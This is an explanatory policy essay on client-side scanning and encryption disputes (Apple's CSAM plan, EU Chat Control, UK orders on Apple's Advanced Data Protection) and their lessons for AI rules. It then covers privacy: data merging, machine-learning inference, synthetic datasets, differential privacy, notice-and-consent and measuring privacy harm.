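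People must then review the alarms. According to Abelson and colleagues, Facebook had 15,000 human moderators and in one year reported more than 20 million cases of suspected child abuse material in the United States. They add that no proper statistics exist on what became of such reports, which makes it hard to judge how much scanning helps children.

Putting the scanner on the phone also lets opponents study it. Programmers reconstructed a version of Apple's hash function that was already in its phone software in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of publication, others had made harmless images with the same fingerprints as different pictures. Someone could use such images to incriminate an enemy or overwhelm the reviewers, although Apple's second hash and human check would make this harder.

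Offenders can also alter prohibited images so that the scanner misses them. In one study that Abelson and colleagues describe, nearly imperceptible changes let 99.9 percent of the images tested escape detection. Looser matching would catch more altered images, but it would also flag so many other images that people could not review them all. Evasion takes some effort, however, and the millions of reports from Facebook suggest that many people take no precautions, so a scanner might still catch careless offenders even if experts can defeat it.

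### Secret lists and expansion

Users can't check what the scanner is looking for. Child-protection organisations can't publish the original abuse images for comparison with the scanner's list, because possessing them is generally illegal. A government that wanted to find dissidents could press a company or an organisation to add pictures of protests or religious leaders to the list. Apple's requirement that organisations in two jurisdictions supply each entry makes this harder, but two governments could cooperate, and Apple could drop the requirement under pressure. Abelson and colleagues note that Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

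A software update could also extend the scan from photos bound for iCloud to every file on the phone, or from images to text. One precedent is Green Dam, a program that China required on all new PCs in 2009. It was advertised as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

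The authors therefore regard universal scanning as bulk interception without a warrant or suspicion. They praised Apple for publishing its design and for delaying the launch after researchers demonstrated attacks on the hash function. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) lists that decision in the background to the European debate.

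Earlier that year Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, had defended client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They saw no reason why it could not be safe in many situations, and suggested that several child-protection groups could vouch for the list so that no government controlled it. This would make secret additions harder, but it would not stop a government from openly requiring additions by law or changing who had to approve them. So much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards would survive political pressure, which engineers cannot settle on their own.

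Commsrisk, a telecommunications trade site, raised another objection when academics opposed Britain's Online Safety Bill. It accepted their technical points but said that an honest opponent must admit that some children would suffer preventable harm without the bill. This is a fair criticism of arguments that discuss only the risks of scanning. Weighing those risks against the harm to children would require the outcome statistics that Abelson and colleagues say are missing.

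### Where the European and British proposals stand

The European Commission's original 2022 proposal, known to critics as Chat Control, covered encrypted messages. Member governments agreed their own position in November 2025. According to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025), that position centres on requiring platforms to assess the risk of abuse. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the position's assurance that the law could not weaken encryption, but wanted it to say explicitly that client-side scanning is incompatible with encryption.

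Negotiators have since provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026), a community news digest. This should also exclude client-side scanning, though the text is not final. An interim regulation lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted content until 3 April 2028.

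The remaining dispute is over whom services may scan and what they may look for. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described a choice between letting services choose to scan all users and requiring them to scan suspects. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reported that a sixth round of talks in September ended without agreement on private chats. By late November at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, in which adults approach children to abuse them. Parliament wanted only searches for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

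National ambassadors were due to discuss a negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. Breyer (2026), a campaigner, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning on the eve of the ambassadors' meeting. False alarms still matter even with encrypted messages excluded, because finding new images and grooming requires classifiers or similar judgements about content.

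The Global Encryption Coalition notes that Britain's Online Safety Act contains powers that could require client-side scanning. The dispute in Landau, Blaze and Bellovin's January 2026 article is about exceptional access rather than scanning. It concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that only the user's devices can read them. Britain first ordered Apple to provide access to such data worldwide, and Apple responded by withdrawing the feature from British users. After US objections, Britain issued a narrower order in September 2025 for the backups of UK citizens.

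Landau, Blaze and Bellovin argue that the narrower order is not much better. A store of spare keys would attract the kind of state hackers behind Salt Typhoon. Turning the feature off for British users avoids such a store but removes their protection, and it is hard to define who counts as British. A phone would have to distinguish residents from visitors, and might need to account for dual citizenship. Turning the feature back on after a trip requires the user to set up a recovery key by hand. Apple is not allowed to disclose the order, so some of these difficulties may come from press reports rather than the order itself. Landau, Blaze and Bellovin say the details are unclear and assume for simplicity that the order covers residents.

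### Lessons for AI rules

Bellovin connects these disputes to AI in his column *Computer Science and the Law*. After discussing wiretap laws and the Clipper chip, he writes that newer technologies pose "the same sorts of risks", citing generative AI as an example. He asks how copyright law applies to a system trained on nearly everything on the Internet, and who is liable if its false answer libels someone. His remedy is to train people to understand both law and technology. He does not propose any AI rules, so readers have to infer more specific lessons from his other work.

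One such lesson, about definitions, comes from a bill against online pornography that Michigan legislator Josh Schriver introduced in September 2025. *VPN Ban Would Sabotage Cybersecurity in Michigan* (Londoño, 2025) describes the bill's provision on virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and route it through another server. The bill would bar the sale of "circumvention tools," which it defines as anything "designed to bypass internet filtering mechanisms or content restrictions," including VPNs and encrypted tunnels.

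In *Why Legislators Need Technologists* (2025), Bellovin replies that engineers created these technologies to protect traffic and extend company networks, before there were such filters to evade. In 1990, he had described a way to build VPNs. The bill would make Internet providers block tools they use to run their own networks. Finding all the traffic from these tools would require expensive inspection that users could easily defeat. A court might decide that an ordinary business VPN is not "designed to bypass" anything, but a company could not count on that because the bill mentions VPNs by name.

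An AI law that banned tools "designed to bypass" a model's safeguards could cause similar trouble. Researchers use such tools to find weaknesses before criminals do, and criminals may use the same programs. A law against using the tools to cause harm would affect fewer legitimate users, although prosecutors would have to prove the user's intent.

The encryption papers also suggest caution about mandatory monitoring. If a law made AI companies keep all conversations for the police, the archive would attract attackers much as a store of keys would. If a law made them scan every conversation for signs of crime, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Before passing either law, legislators could ask for a working design and a large trial. A 1996 National Academies study similarly recommended that the government gain experience with escrow at scale before promoting it aggressively.

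The history of encryption export controls is weak evidence that controls on advanced AI chips will fail. The United States relaxed its encryption controls around 2000 under pressure from industry, the courts and looser European rules. Encryption software is easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count at a factory or a border. The history is more relevant to AI models that anyone can download, since those are also files. If a law required chips to contain a remote shutdown mechanism, the objections that such mechanisms add complexity and attract attackers would apply.

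Encryption also protects the person using it, while many AI safeguards, such as a model's refusal to explain how to make a bomb, protect others from the user. Abelson and colleagues object that client-side scanning works against the device's owner, but that objection is weaker against a safeguard meant to restrain a dangerous user. They also distinguish between private devices and companies' servers, where many AI systems run. The contrast between encryption and AI safeguards is not absolute, because police want access to encrypted messages partly to protect other people. If a model runs on someone's own phone, a compulsory monitor would raise the same privacy concerns as a photo scanner, and its opponents could study it in the same way.

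## Personal data, synthetic datasets and what machine learning can infer

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but it does little about the records companies build from people's browsing, shopping and travel. In his 2026 book for home users, Bellovin says privacy is lost in three steps, as companies collect data, merge it with data from elsewhere, and infer new facts from the result.

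### How companies learn what nobody told them

Much of the collection happens through advertising. An ad network places ads on many websites and stores a cookie, a small identifying file, in the visitor's browser, so it can recognise the same browser on each site. A Facebook "like" button on another company's page lets Facebook do the same, because the browser fetches the button from Facebook. In one of Bellovin's offline examples, a mechanic in the United States who changes a car's oil can legally sell the odometer reading to a data broker (a company that compiles and sells information about people), because the reading counts as the mechanic's own business record. With the car's model and service dates, the broker can estimate how far the owner drives and how well they look after the car.

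Merging two sets of records requires a key, a value that appears in both. A mechanic has a customer's phone number to text when the car is ready, and an online shop may have the same number. Anyone who obtains both records can join them. A mobile number makes a good key because it usually belongs to one person for years. A name is a poor key. Bellovin, for example, has relatives whose names differ from his only in the middle initial. Shops that lack a key can create one by issuing loyalty cards.

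Machine learning can infer what a customer's records leave out. The software finds the people whose data most resembles the customer's and identifies what they bought or viewed that the customer has not. The store chain Target found that customers tended to make certain purchases a few months before buying nappies and cribs. It sent coupons for baby supplies to customers who fitted the pattern, including a teenage girl whose parents did not know she was pregnant. The method finds correlations without explaining them, and some are baffling. Amazon once told Bellovin that buyers of an item he had looked up also bought an Android charger, an iPhone screen protector and a set of salt and pepper grinders.

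Inference can also work without the content of anyone's messages. Researchers have deduced people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friendships alone, which end-to-end encryption would not have prevented.

Removing names from data protects privacy less than one might expect. In *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin* (2018), a submission to the US Commerce Department, Bellovin points out that most recommendation software doesn't need to know who someone is. A company can draw an intrusive conclusion about customer 48213 and show that customer an ad based on it. The data may also reveal the name indirectly. The place a phone leaves most mornings and returns to most evenings is probably its owner's home, and a second dataset may list who lives there.

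### Personal data inside AI models

Bellovin's main privacy concern about AI is its training data. If that data includes private information about someone, he writes, the information is now available to anyone who uses the system. A search engine might find the same facts, but only for someone who knew which terms to try. A generative model condenses its training data and can bring up obscure facts more easily.

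A model does not retain every fact in its training data, so this claim is too strong if taken literally. Bellovin adds that extracting private data isn't always easy, though it seems generally possible. That weaker claim has good support. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) cites work in which researchers reconstructed training data from image models and large language models.

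Personal data is difficult to delete from a model once training is over. Taking down a web page does not remove what existing models learned from it. The developer could try to suppress output about the person described on the page, but this would depend on the same guardrails that Bellovin has seen users evade.

People have more control over what they type. Bellovin advises them to assume that anything they tell a chatbot will become training data. This is a cautious assumption, but conversations can also reach other people in other ways. Litigants have already subpoenaed chatbot data in copyright cases, and some services show uploaded material to human reviewers. He gives an example involving robot vacuum cleaners, which use cameras to avoid obstacles. A test model photographed a woman on the toilet, and a contractor hired to label the pictures shared the image on Facebook. She had agreed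 to test the machine. Running a model entirely on one's own phone or computer avoids sending data to anyone, but the model has to be smaller and less capable.

### Artificial records in place of real ones

Some organisations have good reasons to share personal data, such as medical research. They have traditionally anonymised it first by removing names and other identifiers, but the remaining details can still identify people. In 2006 AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names, and the New York Times worked out who searcher No. 4417749 was. Removing more details makes people harder to identify but also makes the data less useful.

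*Privacy and Synthetic Datasets* (Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger, 2019) examines synthetic data as an alternative to anonymisation. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that statistically resemble a real dataset. The method generates "almost-but-not-quite replica data", whereas anonymisation removes information.

One common way to produce synthetic data is a generative adversarial network, which pairs two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, say of patients with an age, a diagnosis and a length of stay. The discriminator classifies records from a mixture as real or artificial. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to produce records that the discriminator more often misclassifies as real. Eventually the generator's records follow many of the patterns in the real ones.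 An organisation can then publish the generated records and keep the real data private.

Synthetic data removes the direct link between a published record and a real person. *When Synthetic Data Met Regulation* (2023) notes that no synthetic record corresponds to a single real one, which makes it difficult to single anyone out. However, a generator can also fool the discriminator by copying real records. If only one patient in the training data is 97 and has a rare disease, a model that has memorised that record may produce it almost unchanged. An attacker may also be able to tell that a certain person's record was in the training data, because the model produces records unusually similar to it. If everyone in the dataset was being treated for addiction, the attacker then knows that this person was too.

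The risk depends partly on what the organisation releases. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that modern services often give customers access to the model itself, so they can generate as many datasets as they like. Each query gives an attacker more evidence about what the model has memorised. *An Empirical Evaluation of DP GANs for Social Science* cites Bellovin and his co-authors on the danger that attackers could use such queries to reconstruct the original data. It adds that publishers also have to consider future attacks, since they cannot recall a dataset after releasing it.

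Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger argue that privacy statutes handle synthetic data badly. Some overstate the danger of leaks and prevent reasonably safe sharing, while others understate it and allow sharing that could expose people. For example, a law that covered only real people's records would seem to exempt all synthetic records, including a near-copy of the 97-year-old's. A law that covered everything derived from personal data would restrict even a dataset that revealed nothing about her.

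They conclude that synthetic data is a valid alternative to raw data but "not a cure-all." Reitinger still held this view in a later encyclopedia entry, *Synthetic Data*, which credits the technique with notable advantages over redaction. The attacks don't refute this modest conclusion, but they undermine any claim that data is anonymous merely because it is synthetic. Synthetic data can also protect privacy without being useful. Cofone and Strandburg (2025) stress that its policy implications depend on the background knowledge and assumptions about reality used to produce it. A generator trained on a hospital's unrepresentative patients will produce unrepresentative records, however well it protects those patients' privacy.

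### What differential privacy guarantees

To reduce the risk of leaks, Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger recommend combining synthetic data with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. The computation includes some randomness, and must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, M is the computation, and S is any set of possible outputs. Pr means probability, and e is the constant, about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Since D and D′ are interchangeable, the limit applies in both directions.

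Suppose that without a woman's record, a medical study has a 10 percent chance of producing a result that leads her insurer to raise its prices. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including her record can raise that chance to at most about 11.05 percent. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7 and the chance could rise to about 27 percent. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the formula guarantees her almost no protection.

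The guarantee also covers anything anyone later does with the output. Developers who train a generator with differential privacy can therefore produce any number of synthetic records from it without weakening the protection. That answers the worry about unlimited queries, if ε is small. In practice, neural network developers usually use a slightly looser definition, which allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

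The protection reduces accuracy. To publish a count of people, a statistician can add random noise whose average size is 1/ε, or about ten people when ε is 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters in a group of 5,000, but it is half of a group of 20. More elaborate methods lose less accuracy for the same protection. According to *What is Synthetic Data?*, an article on a site run by differential privacy researchers, an algorithm can produce private synthetic data that preserves an enormous number of a dataset's statistical properties. But it can't preserve all of them accurately, because an attacker could then reconstruct the original data.

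The effect on small groups matters greatly in a census because governments use the results to allocate political representation. *Differential privacy and swapping* (2022), which Bellovin wrote with Miranda Christ and Sarah Radway, compares how two methods of protecting US census data affect privacy and the representation of minorities. Swapping, the Census Bureau's older method, exchanges details between households in different places, so that an outsider cannot be sure that a record describes the household it seems to. The households that most need this protection stand out from their neighbours, often because they belong to a local minority. Swapping therefore records members of small groups in the wrong places. Differential privacy guarantees everyone the same formal limit on disclosure, which swapping does not, but the noise it adds is larger in proportion to a small group.

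Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger say that differential privacy provides "near-perfect" privacy. This is reasonable when ε is small. But *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* reports that small values reduce accuracy so much that practical systems often use large ones, which give an extremely weak guarantee. An organisation that advertises differential privacy without publishing its ε therefore reveals very little about how well it protects personal data.

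Differential privacy, even with a small ε, would not have kept Target from guessing that the girl was pregnant. It limits what a company can learn from the presence of any one customer in its data. The link between certain purchases and pregnancy comes from thousands of customers and would remain without any one of them. Target could apply that link to the girl's own purchases. Protecting people from such inferences requires limits on what companies may do with data, which is a matter of law as much as mathematics.

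### Why notice and consent no longer works

Privacy law today relies largely on notice and consent, under which a company discloses its practices and the user agrees to them. In his 2018 comments, Bellovin traces this approach to the Fair Information Practice Principles, which a US government committee set out in 1973. The principles forbade secret databases and required an organisation to get a person's consent before using their data for a new purpose. The US Privacy Act and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are based on these principles.

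In the United States, this consent is often a fiction. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) explains that a company posts a notice, and the law treats people as having consented if they keep doing business with it or fail to opt out. Bellovin cites McDonald and Cranor's estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policies of the sites they visit. Chief Justice John Roberts has admitted that he doesn't read the fine print. People who do read it may learn little from phrases such as "we may collect" information from "business partners."

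Advertising makes the task even harder. Websites often get their ads from another company, which may pass the request on to others, each with its own policy. The New York Times told its readers that it had no control over how these companies used their tracking technology. Specialists at the publisher Vox Media needed about an hour to find the source of one fraudulent ad on its sites, and an ordinary reader could not realistically do the same for every ad on a page.

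People also cannot ask to see or correct records they don't know exist. The data broker Acxiom had information on 700 million consumers, but between 2009 and mid-2012 no more than 342 people a year asked to see their files. At most 16 a year supplied enough information to receive their files.

A more basic problem with machine learning is that nobody can tell which item in a record led a complex model to a particular answer, so nobody can confirm that a company used the item only for the agreed purpose. Google, for example, uses a person's approximate location to find the nearest branch of a restaurant, which most people want, but also to help build an advertising profile. In *Protecting Privacy Differently* (2018), a blog post summarising his comments, Bellovin concludes that the present approach to protecting privacy is broken.

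Others think notice and consent is worth repairing. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, propose that consent should count only if the company can show that the person understood the important terms. A click would no longer be enough to prove agreement, and companies would have a strong reason to write clearly. But people still wouldn't have time to read every policy, and a company cannot explain an inference that it has not yet thought of making. Susser, in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, defends only the notices, arguing that disclosures are valuable even if they don't lead to meaningful consent. Bellovin's own work gives some support to this, because he uses companies' privacy policies as evidence of how widely they share data. If notice and consent has to stay, he wants companies to use a short standard label, like the one on food, and to include the practices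 of every advertiser on their pages.

### Limits on use

Bellovin's preferred interim measure is to regulate what companies do with data, an approach that President Obama's science advisers had recommended in 2014. A committee would define categories of use, such as email marketing, and people would choose which ones to allow. The choice would apply to the data wherever it went. People would have to refuse marketing emails only once, perhaps through a central registry like the US "Do Not Call" list for telephone sales. A company that put its activity in the wrong category would be committing a deceptive practice, which the FTC could punish.

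Use controls reach inference more directly than limits on collection do. A rule against predicting pregnancy for advertising would have applied to Target even though the company had collected the sales records legitimately. But Bellovin raises several objections himself:

- **Categories.** Companies would want broad ones and privacy advocates narrow ones, and someone would have to keep the list up to date.
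- **Later consent.** Data can be useful decades after its collection, when the people it describes are hard to find. Researchers who linked a 1960 aptitude test to Alzheimer's disease could locate only 38 percent of those who had taken it.
- **Later misuse.** The US government used census data to help intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. A limit on use protects nobody if whoever holds the data ignores it, whereas "data that does not exist cannot be abused."
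- **Free speech.** In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated restrictions on how people use information in their possession as a First Amendment issue.

He thinks the last of these may be fatal to a statute that simply bans certain uses. To avoid this problem, he proposes conditional consent, in which people hand over data only to companies that promise to respect their choices. The FTC could then act against a company that broke its promise. This still relies on consent, but it asks much less of people than hundreds of separate policies do. The choices themselves could identify someone, because 24 yes-or-no categories allow more than 16 million combinations, and an unusual combination could be used to track the person who chose it.

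Enforcement is also difficult, because an auditor will struggle to show that a company used data for a forbidden purpose if nobody can tell which data led to a model's answer. It would be easier to check what the company does with the answer, such as whether it sends coupons for baby supplies to people who have told it nothing about a pregnancy.

Bellovin described use controls as a stopgap and asked for research on a new basis for privacy law. He continued the discussion in a 2025 law-journal article, *Rethinking Privacy Regulation*. Meanwhile, the FTC had begun to move in a similar direction. In *After Notice and Choice*, Khan, Levine and Nguyen (2025) describe the agency's shift from rules about disclosure to limits on what companies do, using its power to forbid unfair practices. They report rare bipartisan support for several of the changes but acknowledge that the agency's direction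 is uncertain under a new administration.

### Measuring the harm from inference

Bellovin's 2018 comments also address a limit on the FTC's power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury." The agency has usually counted financial loss and risks to health or safety, but not emotional or speculative harm. Bellovin considers this inadequate. He cites two students who lost no money, but whose parents learned that they were gay because someone had added them to a Facebook group, with devastating effects on their families.

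Many privacy violations are less dramatic, and people usually object to them because they are creepy. Bellovin, who cares deeply about privacy, admits in his book that there seems to be no better reason to object to ads that follow people around the web. Courts and regulators can do little about creepiness because, according to *Privacy Nicks* (2024), they mostly ask whether a harm has crossed a threshold, and creepiness does not. People also disagree about what is creepy. In a week-long field study, 200 people looked at visualisations of their own tracking data, some of which suggested an interest in reproductive health. No more than 66 percent of them found any single visualisation creepy.

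The word "privacy" causes some confusion because it covers two kinds of harm. Calo, in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, distinguishes the unwelcome feeling of being watched from the unexpected or forced use of information against a person. A company that secretly infers that a woman is pregnant and charges her more has used information against her, even if she never felt watched.

Bellovin has been trying to replace the complaint about creepiness with a measurement. *Predictive Privacy* (2021), an undergraduate thesis by Radway that he advised, was an early attempt. It proposed a way to model the harm a dataset could do once machine learning and database matching are taken into account. One of her experiments applied machine learning to social networks on WhatsApp, and another matched Tinder profiles with university directories. They correspond, respectively, to inference and merging, two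 steps in Bellovin's account of how people lose privacy. Bellovin has since pursued the idea in a January 2026 draft with Shreya Kochar and Zhibin Shen, and in *Quantifying creepiness*, an article with Kochar due in 2027.

If regulators could measure how much a dataset adds to a company's ability to predict something sensitive, they could compare practices without asking whether each one feels creepy. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy*, which is independent of Bellovin's project, gives a mathematical reason to want such a measure. It proves that neither predictability nor differential privacy guarantees the other, so a system can satisfy differential privacy and still allow good predictions about sensitive facts.

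Whether a correct prediction harms someone depends on what it reveals. A company that correctly guesses that someone likes broccoli has probably done them no harm, while an equally accurate guess about their sexual orientation could ruin their life. Any measure of privacy harm therefore needs to weight facts differently, and people will disagree about the weights much as they disagree about creepiness. *Privacy Harms* (Cofone and Robertson, 2018) offers one way to include such differences. It treats privacy loss as a matter of degree, based on how much other people learn about someone, and builds that person's own preferences into the model, though a regulator would still have to find out what those preferences are.

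It is also unclear whose data a regulator should restrict. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, uses the same term for a collective problem, in which companies make predictions about one person by comparing them with anonymous data from many others. Each contributor may have consented and suffered no harm, yet their combined data can be used to predict something about a person who never agreed to it. Removing any one contributor would barely change the prediction, so a measure applied to one contributor at a time would detect almost no problem.

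A measure based only on accuracy would also miss the harm caused by false inferences. In 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported on people whose TiVo video recorders had made mistaken inferences about them from the programmes they watched, apparently including that one viewer was gay. A bad television recommendation is easy to ignore, but if a lender or benefits agency relied on an equally bad inference, the person would need a way to contest it.
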